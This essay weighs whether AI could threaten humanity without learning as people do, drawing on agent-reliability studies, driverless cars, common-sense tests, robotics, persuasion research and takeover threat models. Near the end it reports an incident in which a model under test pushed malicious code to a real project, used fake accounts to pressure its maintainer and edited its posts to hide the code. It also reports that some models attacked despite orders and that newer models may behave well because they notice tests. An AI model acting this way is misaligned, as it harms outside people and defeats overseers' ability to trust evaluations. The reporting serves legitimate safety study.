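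Later results undermine the study's broad conclusion. Models have solved open problems in mathematics, whose answers they couldn't have memorised, and GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people. These results don't settle whether models are still sensitive to wording, but there is evidence on that from 2026.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as looking things up on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. They had another model rewrite each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. They also renamed fields, changed date formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

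Most models handled the technical faults and format changes nearly as well as normal conditions. Rewording the request, such as saying "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", caused more trouble, though how much varied greatly between models. The newest models were generally a little better at this than older ones. The results stop at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so they don't cover the models of autumn 2026.

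### What a constant failure rate implies

METR measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, defined as the time a skilled person needs to do them. METR's headline figure is the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success.

Half the time isn't good enough for most work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how long tasks can be if they must succeed more often. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance. If T<sub>50</sub> is the half-success length, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

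0.5<sup>t/T<sub>50</sub></sup>

To find the length at which an agent succeeds with probability *p*, set this equal to *p* and solve for *t*:

t = T<sub>50</sub> × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

For *p* = 0.99, the ratio of logarithms is 0.01005/0.693, or 1/69. So a system that succeeds half the time on 69-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about one hour. For a 99.9% success rate, the tasks would have to be about six minutes long, and each additional nine in the success rate would divide that length by ten.

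Under the model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to get through both days without failing. The model also suggests that agents rarely recover from their mistakes, since one bad step wouldn't ruin the whole task if the agent noticed and fixed it.

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant failure rate by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. The curve replaces *t*/T<sub>50</sub> in the formula with (*t*/T<sub>50</sub>)<sup>k</sup>. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*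 and gave up the assumption.

The choice of curve makes an enormous difference, as the table shows for a system that succeeds half the time on 69-hour tasks. METR uses a third kind of curve. The figures for it assume that the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time is a fifth of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, which is typical of METR's measurements.

| Assumption | Length for 80% success | Length for 99% success | Success on 690-hour tasks |
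|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 22 hours | 1 hour | 0.1% |
| METR's curve | 14 hours | 20 minutes | 12% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6, typical of models | 10 hours | 4 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.37, as for people | 3 hours | 3 seconds | 20% |

So the one-hour figure is probably too optimistic, while the constant rate is too pessimistic about very long tasks. None of these estimates should be taken too literally. The last row implies that someone who can finish half of all 69-hour projects fails one in a hundred three-second tasks, which is hard to believe. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and a logistic curve like METR's for another seven, so we can't tell from the data which is right. Ord calls the 99% lengths "deeply uncertain".

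### What METR's measurements can show

No METR measurement establishes that an AI system can succeed half the time on 69-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that METR has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and concludes that the choice of tasks affects the results more than the choice of curve.

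The figures have become imprecise, as the early 2026 result for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the model succeeds half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On the constant-rate model, this would mean 99% success on tasks of about ten minutes, with a range of about five minutes to nearly an hour.

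The abilities of later models are even harder to estimate. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR doesn't report a 99% length for any model, because doing so would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

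The existing data can still test the constant-rate model at lower levels of success. The model predicts that the 80% length is about a third of the 50% length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's method, found that the 80% length was only a sixth to a quarter of the 50% length. Agents are therefore less dependable on shorter tasks than the model predicts.

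If every task of a given length were equally hard and each minute carried the same risk of failure, succeeding four times in a row would be as likely as succeeding once at a task four times as long. Requiring four straight successes would then shrink the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time by a factor of 4. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's runs in which that length shrank by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Another analysis found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

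On tasks near the length at which GPT-5 succeeds half the time, METR found that the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Much of what looks like random failure is therefore a difference between tasks. Users can learn which tasks to hand over, but retrying a failed task is less likely to help than if the model had an even chance of success on every task.

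It also undermines the idea that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Each task might have a constant failure rate, high for some tasks and low for others. Nearly all the successes on long tasks would then come from those with low failure rates, so the overall success rate would fall slowly with length even though no agent improves partway through. Zhao proves that one can't tell from METR's curve whether this is happening or the failure rate really falls, or even rises, during a task. The same doubt applies to Hamilton's suggestion that people are better at correcting errors, because the human data mix people of different abilities.

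Zhao also ran four experiments with two open models, giving them a shorter and a longer task that began with the same steps. Doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on those opening steps every time. Longer lists in the input caused much of the drop. So an agent can do worse on a long task from the start, before errors build up.

### Whether reliability improves more slowly than capability

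METR's figures suggest that the tasks AI systems can complete reliably are lengthening about as fast as the tasks they complete half the time, but remain shorter. In the 2025 paper, the length of task that models complete 50% of the time doubled every 207 days, and the 80% length doubled every 204 days. If the 80% length is a fifth of the 50% length, it trails by 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months. At the same pace, the 99% length would trail by three and a half years on the constant-rate model and nearly six years on the Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6. Faster progress would shorten these delays proportionally.

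Rabanser and colleagues reach a gloomier conclusion. They measured whether agents behave the same way each time, withstand small changes, and know when they are likely to be wrong. Across models released over 24 months, the combined score for these abilities rose only slightly, while accuracy rose a lot. The combined score improved moderately on customer service tasks and barely at all on general-assistant tasks. The newest models were better at stating how confident they should be on average, but on the general-assistant tasks they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

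One of the group's measures, consistency, makes progress look slower than it is. For each task, it takes the share *p* of successful runs and computes (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect 1, while a better model that succeeds in three runs out of five gets 0.04, although most people would much rather have it. The measure is useful to someone who needs predictable behaviour, but a model that is just beginning to solve hard tasks will do badly on it. The group acknowledges that its choice of measures is subjective, and it tried only one harness on each set of tasks.

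The two findings are compatible because people give better agents harder tasks. On any fixed task, each generation fails less often than the last, but on the harder tasks it fails about as often as its predecessors did on easier ones. Cotra's post reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. A year earlier, according to Ord, the best model had a 50% success rate on tasks of only one hour.

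Hamilton's results are consistent with this. Better models had lower failure rates throughout, but *k* did not tend to move towards the human value. Larger models don't seem to be acquiring whatever makes people's success fall off more slowly on long tasks.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse when a task is messy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's scale with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that difference may come from the estimates, which Naam derives from general test scores and which go well beyond what METR can measure, but this probably doesn't explain all of it.

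In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI ability.

### Driverless cars

Driving exposes AI systems to unfamiliar conditions over very long distances, and there are good records of how people perform. By November 2026, Waymo had compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Fortune reported that the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the difference is too large for modest errors in the comparison to reverse.

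It can't show much about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

On November 11, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of them had driven into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The state's motor vehicle department also cited an incident with highway patrol cars on another freeway, and called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video in which a Waymo tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo stopped its freeway rides everywhere but continued its service on city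 streets.

Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) adds that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June and changed their software. The changes did not fix the problem, even though nobody was trying to fool the cars.

The safety record and the suspension are consistent because most miles are ordinary. A car can be much safer than a person on average and still misread a scene that a learner driver would understand. Cones can be laid out differently every night, and a police car driving slowly across all the lanes is rare enough that a fleet may have few examples to learn from. A person who has never seen such a roadblock can still guess what the police want. The fleet has already driven far more than any person ever will, so more driving alone may not solve this quickly.

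The incidents also point to a risk that doesn't appear in an average. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the others may well misread it too, whereas human drivers make different mistakes. Shared software also makes mistakes easier to fix, because a successful correction reaches the whole fleet at once, while new human drivers each have to learn the lesson themselves.

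### Whether people are the right standard

People fall for optical illusions, phishing emails and confidence tricks. Several hundred die in American work-zone crashes every year, usually with a human driving. On Ord's reading of METR's 2025 data, skilled people succeeded only about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, though still more than 20% of the time at twelve-hour tasks. A machine's occasional failures are best judged against how often a person would fail in its place.

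The right way to judge whether a machine should do a job is to compare it with a person doing the same job, and Waymo's cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. The comparison is less useful when someone is trying to fool the machine, because a model could be as hard to fool as a person on any single attempt and still be far less secure. A swindler gets only a few chances with each victim, who may grow suspicious or call the police. An attacker with a copy of a model can try millions of inputs in private, keep one that works, and use it against every system running that model.

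Human performance can also be too low a standard. Nobody would accept a braking system that failed as often as drivers forget to brake. An agent that handles a million requests a day with a 99% success rate makes 10,000 mistakes a day, more than any employee could make. The error rate people will tolerate depends on how many decisions the machine makes, how much harm each mistake does, and whether someone can catch it in time.

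On robustness, premise 2 holds for hostile conditions and messy long tasks, but no longer everywhere, since machines can already drive on city streets with fewer injuries than human drivers. Premise 3 is harder to defend, because failure rates on tasks of any given length have been falling quickly. Premise 1 assumes an answer to a separate question, whether a system with these weaknesses could still be dangerous.

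## Common sense and what its failures show

Common sense is the remaining part of the learning gap and the hardest to measure, because nobody can list what it contains. Anyone who packs a car knows that a bag too big for the boot won't go in the glove compartment either, but nobody would think to list it. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who called common sense "the dark matter of artificial intelligence" because people see its effects everywhere but can't quite say what it is. She adds that a person also has to use this knowledge to recognise a situation, predict what will happen next and decide what to do.

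Without a definition, researchers have had to test samples of common sense and hope that the samples stand for the rest.

### The rise and fall of the Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The machine has to say what "it" refers to. In this sentence the answer is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", the answer is the suitcase. Levesque called a pair of sentences like this a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example.

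The machine gets only one sentence of each pair, picked at random. The two differ by only one word, so any shortcut that ignores that word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, will be right half the time. The writers also tried to avoid sentences that word associations could settle. They would have rejected a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. This made the schemas slow to write. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of them in the summer of 2010, at three an hour.

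People answer about 95% of Winograd schemas correctly, according to Kocijan, Davis and colleagues in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Machines stayed near 50% for years. At the only contest, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun problems. The first system to beat chance on the schemas themselves scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% in May 2019 with a pretrained language model, and another group reached 90.1% that November.

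Hardly anyone concluded that machines now had common sense. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email that clever engineers would find tricks for this one kind of puzzle without getting any closer to understanding. Another researcher had guessed that a smart graduate student would solve it.

There were also flaws in the test. A later study found that simple word associations were enough for 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set. In one of these a tree crashes through a roof, and "it" has to be repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees. But this can't account for much of the score, because a program that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would average only 57%. Leakage is a more serious problem. The sentences had been on the web for years, and hundreds of articles had quoted the trophy and the suitcase, so a model trained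 on web text could have met the answers. When one group corrected for leakage, loose scoring and leftover clues, the models' scores dropped considerably. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for it. (A current chatbot can explain the suitcase sentence perfectly well, but by now it has had plenty of chances to read the explanation.)

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, concede that the critics were right and that solving the schemas is no substitute for common sense. Hofstadter had made this objection eight years before any machine came close to passing, so it wasn't invented to explain away the machines' success, though it may look that way because Levesque had offered the test as an improvement on Turing's. Davis wrote 60 more schemas in 2015 and, as of 2022, had never published them. Testing today's models on those would be an easy way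 to find out how much of the success came from leakage.

### Everyday questions in 2026

SimpleBench is a newer test with more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and deliberately misleading wording. In one sample question, someone drops ice cubes into a pan while frying an egg, and the test-taker has to say how many whole cubes are left after three minutes. The question includes a lot of arithmetic, but the answer is none because the cubes melt.

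The human score on SimpleBench is 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, scored 41.7%, and by November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%. Doroshenko, who tracks AI test results in a newsletter, listed Claude Fable 5 at 81.9% in June 2026. Since then Claude Fable 5.1 has scored 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, according to Tabbit. Both models already have successors.

So machines have narrowly passed the human score, but that score is uncertain. It comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, and with only 225 answers, chance alone could shift the average by five points in either direction. From these figures, we can say only that machines are about level with ordinary people. Even so, machines have improved greatly, from half the human score to all of it in about two years.

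Models can reach that average and still make mistakes that few people would make. Early in 2026, a question spread online that asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash your car. Several leading chatbots recommended walking. A question like this stops being useful as a test within weeks, because people post it widely with the answer, and a newer model that gets it right may only be repeating what it has read.

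Tests of physical reasoning showed a wider gap in 2025. In *IntPhys 2*, Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta showed models short simulated videos, some with physically impossible events, such as an object vanishing while out of sight. People could almost always tell which videos were possible, while most models did no better than guessing. Those models are now well over a year old, and much of the evidence on current ones comes from robots.

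### Why easy things are hard

Mitchell's paper gives a reason why a machine that does well on written questions might still be unable to tidy a kitchen. She describes four mistakes that lead people to overestimate progress in AI. The most important one for robots is assuming that whatever is easy for people is easy for machines. Walking down a crowded pavement feels effortless because evolution has had an enormously long time to perfect it and we do it largely without awareness, while chess feels hard because we play it slowly and consciously. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily play draughts like an adult, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible.

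Mitchell also thinks people are too quick to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The names of tests make the mistake easier, because a program that beats people at a "reading comprehension" test sounds as though it reads better than they do, when it may only have learned shortcuts. Finally, she disputes the idea that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body.

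The Winograd schemas fit this account very well, but other parts of it are out of date. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation, along with walking down a crowded pavement, among the things that are easy for people but had turned out to be very hard for machines. Chatbots were conversing fluently by the end of 2022.

The monkey comparison has also become less convincing, because one model now does many different things. The evaluation firm Playground rated 21 language models on how well they control robots by writing programs. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports that models that were better at programming were usually better at controlling robots too, with a rank correlation of 0.81, and that language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed for robots. This shouldn't have happened if progress on narrow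 tasks never carried over to other tasks. But the top two, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are much better with robots than expected from their programming scores. Playground suspects that their developers trained them specifically for robots, in which case Mitchell's warning applies to part of the gain.

### What robots can do

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A model gets five practice runs at each of ten tasks and keeps only the notes and programs it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

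GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Forty of Astra's successes came from four tasks it never failed: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, and walking the robot to its goal, which every model did every time. On the other six tasks, Astra succeeded only about a third of the time. Consistent with Moravec's paradox, the models struggled with household chores. Together they got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

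But the laundry result may not be a failure of common sense. Any of these models can explain how to load a washing machine, but they can't get a limp shirt through a round hole with three-fingered hands. To separate knowledge from dexterity, someone would have to let a person steer the same simulated robot through the same controls. How a model is connected to the robot also matters a great deal. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot.

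The test also leaves out a lot of what makes real homes difficult. Simulated cloth and water only approximate the real thing, breaking a plate has no consequences, and no task involves another person.

Real robots are improving quickly from a lower level. A test by the robotics company XDOF gives a two-armed robot 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2%. Some of the tasks, such as pulling on a towel to bring a soft toy within reach, come closer to testing common sense than loading laundry does. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed before. On an easier test with a single real arm, the same model scored 79 out of 100, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

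The best language model finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, another real-robot test. Playground estimates that each completed task takes about half an hour and $115. It calculates that the model would finish nine in ten within a year if progress continued at the pace since September, but only a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. Three months of data are little basis for choosing between these projections.

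Google DeepMind has gone furthest outside the laboratory. Parada (2026) announced the company's newest model for turning images and instructions into movement in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot running the company's models took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

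That is one job with a known set of parts in a setting engineers made predictable, so it hardly tests common sense. Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts there were, how long the trial lasted or whether the robot kept up with the line. At 96%, one attempt in 25 fails, and how much this matters depends on whether the robot detects the failure and tries again or a worker has to fix it.

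Such skills can be patchy. In July 2026, the previous version of the model could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time, according to Google DeepMind's own figures in Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Screwing a bulb in is harder for people too, since they have to line up the thread, but an adult who can do one task can nearly always do the other.

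On common sense, then, premise 2 is still true of machines that have to handle physical objects. Published scores no longer support it for written questions, though a few odd failures remain.

### What one more failure proves

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician in Gothenburg, thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from such failures. His *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* (2021) describes an automatic camera that was supposed to follow the ball at a football match but followed a linesman's bald head. People share clips like this as proof that machines lack common sense and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be far off.

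Häggström replies that "common sense" is usually just a label for any ability at which people still beat machines. AGI by definition has all of those abilities, so until it arrives, people will always be able to find something that machines do worse. He adds that a machine could just as fairly point to chess and conclude that people have no common sense.

Mitchell partly agrees, describing "common sense" as a kind of umbrella term for what today's AI lacks. But its meaning isn't quite as flexible as Häggström suggests. Mitchell also includes infants' core knowledge, the kind that Chollet's ARC puzzles require. Psychologists described this core knowledge, which never included chess, long before today's models existed.

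His main point survives this, and it is clearest in terms of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that advanced AI is near, and then sees a chatbot make an idiotic mistake. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability,

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this if AI is near) / (chance of seeing this if AI is far)

The old odds that advanced AI is near are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. We can put the chance that such a mistake turns up at 100% if advanced AI is far off and 98% if it is near. The second number is so high because people go looking for mistakes, and a chatbot that answers a billion questions a day and gets one in a million absurdly wrong will give them a thousand absurd answers a day to find. The new odds are 0.42, so the probability falls only from 30% to 29.6%, and the clip is almost no evidence that advanced AI is far off.

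This argument works only against failures that somebody picked out, not against a failure rate on questions that nobody chose for being embarrassing. Suppose the best models score half as well as people on a broad test of everyday reasoning, and suppose this result has a 20% chance of happening if advanced AI is near and an 80% chance if it is far. Then a 30% probability that advanced AI is near drops to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but some numbers like them must be right if test scores are evidence of how near advanced AI is.

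The same reasoning applies to a model that does not fall so far short. With those numbers, such a model has an 80% chance of appearing if advanced AI is near and a 20% chance if it is far, so seeing one should raise the probability that advanced AI is near from 30% to 63%. Anyone who counted o1-preview's 41.7% on SimpleBench as evidence that AGI was distant should therefore count the later score of 86.6% as evidence that it is closer. They can reasonably give the later score less weight because developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles, but the low score also deserved less weight because the test's makers set out to write questions that models get wrong.

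The kind of failure matters as well. Häggström mentions a program that solved the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban better than people, apparently without having learned that a box in a corner is stuck there for good, which every human player soon notices. So an AI can have superhuman skill at a task and still make a beginner's mistake. Other failures directly prevent an AI from doing the job in question. If newer models still can't get a sock into a washing machine after nine months, that will be good evidence against robot housekeepers in the near future, but much weaker evidence about an AI that works entirely through a computer.

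Even when models fail a task every time, we can infer little about how long they will keep failing. Before GPT-6.2 Astra, models had tried 143 times to spread out XDOF's T-shirt and failed every time. If they had been able to do it even 2% of the time, the chance of 143 straight failures would have been only about 6%. The failures were therefore strong evidence about those models, but not about the next one. Experts have misjudged this too. The designer of a set of everyday tasks for humanoid robots thought that jobs such as putting a key in a lock would need a sense of touch. Robots beat his test within months, and in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* he said he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

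The robots learned the task from people who had steered a robot through it hundreds of times. A child who can open one door with a key doesn't need hundreds of lessons to open the next. How far a new ability extends to other tasks is therefore more informative than its first appearance. If a robot that has learned to fold shirts can then handle a fitted sheet it has never practised on, the developers have improved more than its performance on the tested task.

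## Whether AI could threaten humanity without learning as people do

Premise 1 of the doubters' argument is that an AI would have to learn and cope about as well as people do before it could threaten humanity. Doubters usually take this for granted. Testing it means asking what an AI would have to do to threaten humanity, and which of those tasks require data efficiency, robustness or common sense.

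### What a threat would take

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two paths to human extinction. In the first, people misuse an AI or have an accident with it, for instance by using it to develop biological or chemical weapons. In the second, an AI escapes human control and pursues goals that conflict with human interests. Such a takeover requires a much more capable AI, because nobody is helping it on purpose.

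The table lists the abilities involved and how much each seems to depend on the three parts of the learning gap. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Ability | Needed for | Data efficiency | Robustness | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill, such as breaking into computers | Attack and takeover | Little | Some | Little |
| Persuading and deceiving people | Mainly takeover | Little | Some | Some |
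| Gaining money, computers and equipment | Attack and takeover | Little | Some | Some |
| Planning over months or years | Mainly takeover | Some | A lot | A lot |
| Adapting to resistance | Mainly takeover | A lot | A lot | A lot |

Technical skill depends least on the gap because developers can give a model almost unlimited practice. A program can check whether the model got into a test computer, so the model can learn even if it fails a million times. It is less clear how much gaining resources depends on the gap. Trading and freelance programming are well-documented skills, but banks and websites are always looking for fraud. Adapting to resistance depends on all three parts, because the opponents choose what happens next.

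### Why inefficient learning can still pay

Patel emphasizes the data gap more than most people do, but he doesn't think it stops machines from being useful. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines a person who has to read every public program on the code-sharing site GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train this person, because the reading would take a lifetime and the person could then work on only one project at a time. A developer can train a model on all those programs in one run and then spread the cost over billions of sessions.

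Some invented numbers illustrate this effect. Suppose it costs $500 million to teach a model a skill and $50,000 to teach a person. If the model uses the skill in five billion sessions, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each. A person who does ten jobs each working day for thirty years does about 70,000 jobs, so their training adds about 70 cents to the cost of each. The model costs 10,000 times as much to train, but its training cost per use is about one-seventh of the person's.

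This arithmetic applies only to skills that many people will pay for. There is no market for overthrowing governments, but companies already want most of the skills in the table, such as programming, finding security flaws, selling things and running long projects. Anyone who later misuses those skills won't have to pay for the training.

Computer security is the clearest case. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated networks. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the model broke all the way through one network in six out of ten attempts and through the other, which no earlier model had completed, in three out of ten. An attacker can do well with a failure rate that would get an employee fired.

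A dangerous system can be much narrower than a language model. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI system built to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Such a system needs no common sense. But to turn one of those molecules into a weapon, someone still has to make it and spread it, and machines remain poor at handling physical things.

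Patel also thinks direct training works only for tasks common enough to practise in advance. He thinks even software engineers regularly meet problems very different from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. An AI takeover would consist largely of such unfamiliar problems.

### Out-arguing the champions

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000.

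The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something non-political. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Most of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The coaching didn't make them significantly more persuasive.

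The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to about the same length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were bad at telling which claims were false.

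So machines beat the experts here without any special insight into people, which counts against premise 1. The AI also influenced what people did with real money. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

But most of the effect wore off. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. The participants were also volunteers with little at stake. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.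 The participants gave away only a few pence, which hardly tests that prediction. Persuading a technician to hand over control of a power station would be much harder, and the AI would also have to keep the technician from having second thoughts.

### The July 2026 test

In July 2026, AISI had seven models try to break into simulated networks, in 122 runs in total. It left the internet connected so that the models could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The public can't get the models without those filters.

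AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

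Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. In some runs, faulty instructions implied that the task had no solution within the rules, which may have encouraged cheating. But the model also went out of bounds in runs where it had what it needed.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects to the idea of a takeover by imagining a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of learned responses, each suited to a particular situation. It would do its job well without ever looking for strange new ways to do it, and Grace guessed that the AI systems of 2022 were more like this robot than like determined planners. Mythos 5 did look for strange new ways when it tried to solve a puzzle on a simulated network by deceiving a stranger who had nothing to do with the exercise. But it was still trying to finish its assigned job, and nothing in the incident suggests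 that it sought power for any other purpose.

AISI researchers later replayed the attack with a simulated internet. During long tasks, the software replaces the model's older work with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that even with 16 edits, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked the model directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, even after only about four edits.

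So the model had the relevant knowledge but often failed to act on it during a hard task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over less well to long tasks than to direct questions. If so, a failure of robustness made the model more dangerous, whereas under premise 1 such failures are a protection.

Five other models in the replay, including the newer Mythos 5.1, also frequently attacked after saying that it would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer still, did not attack. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often noticed that it might be in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains why newer models behaved better. If awareness is the explanation, good behaviour in a test is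 weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often.

### Many attempts, and human accomplices

A machine that often fails can make up for it by trying again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or 99.3%. Copies of a model can make those attempts at the same time.

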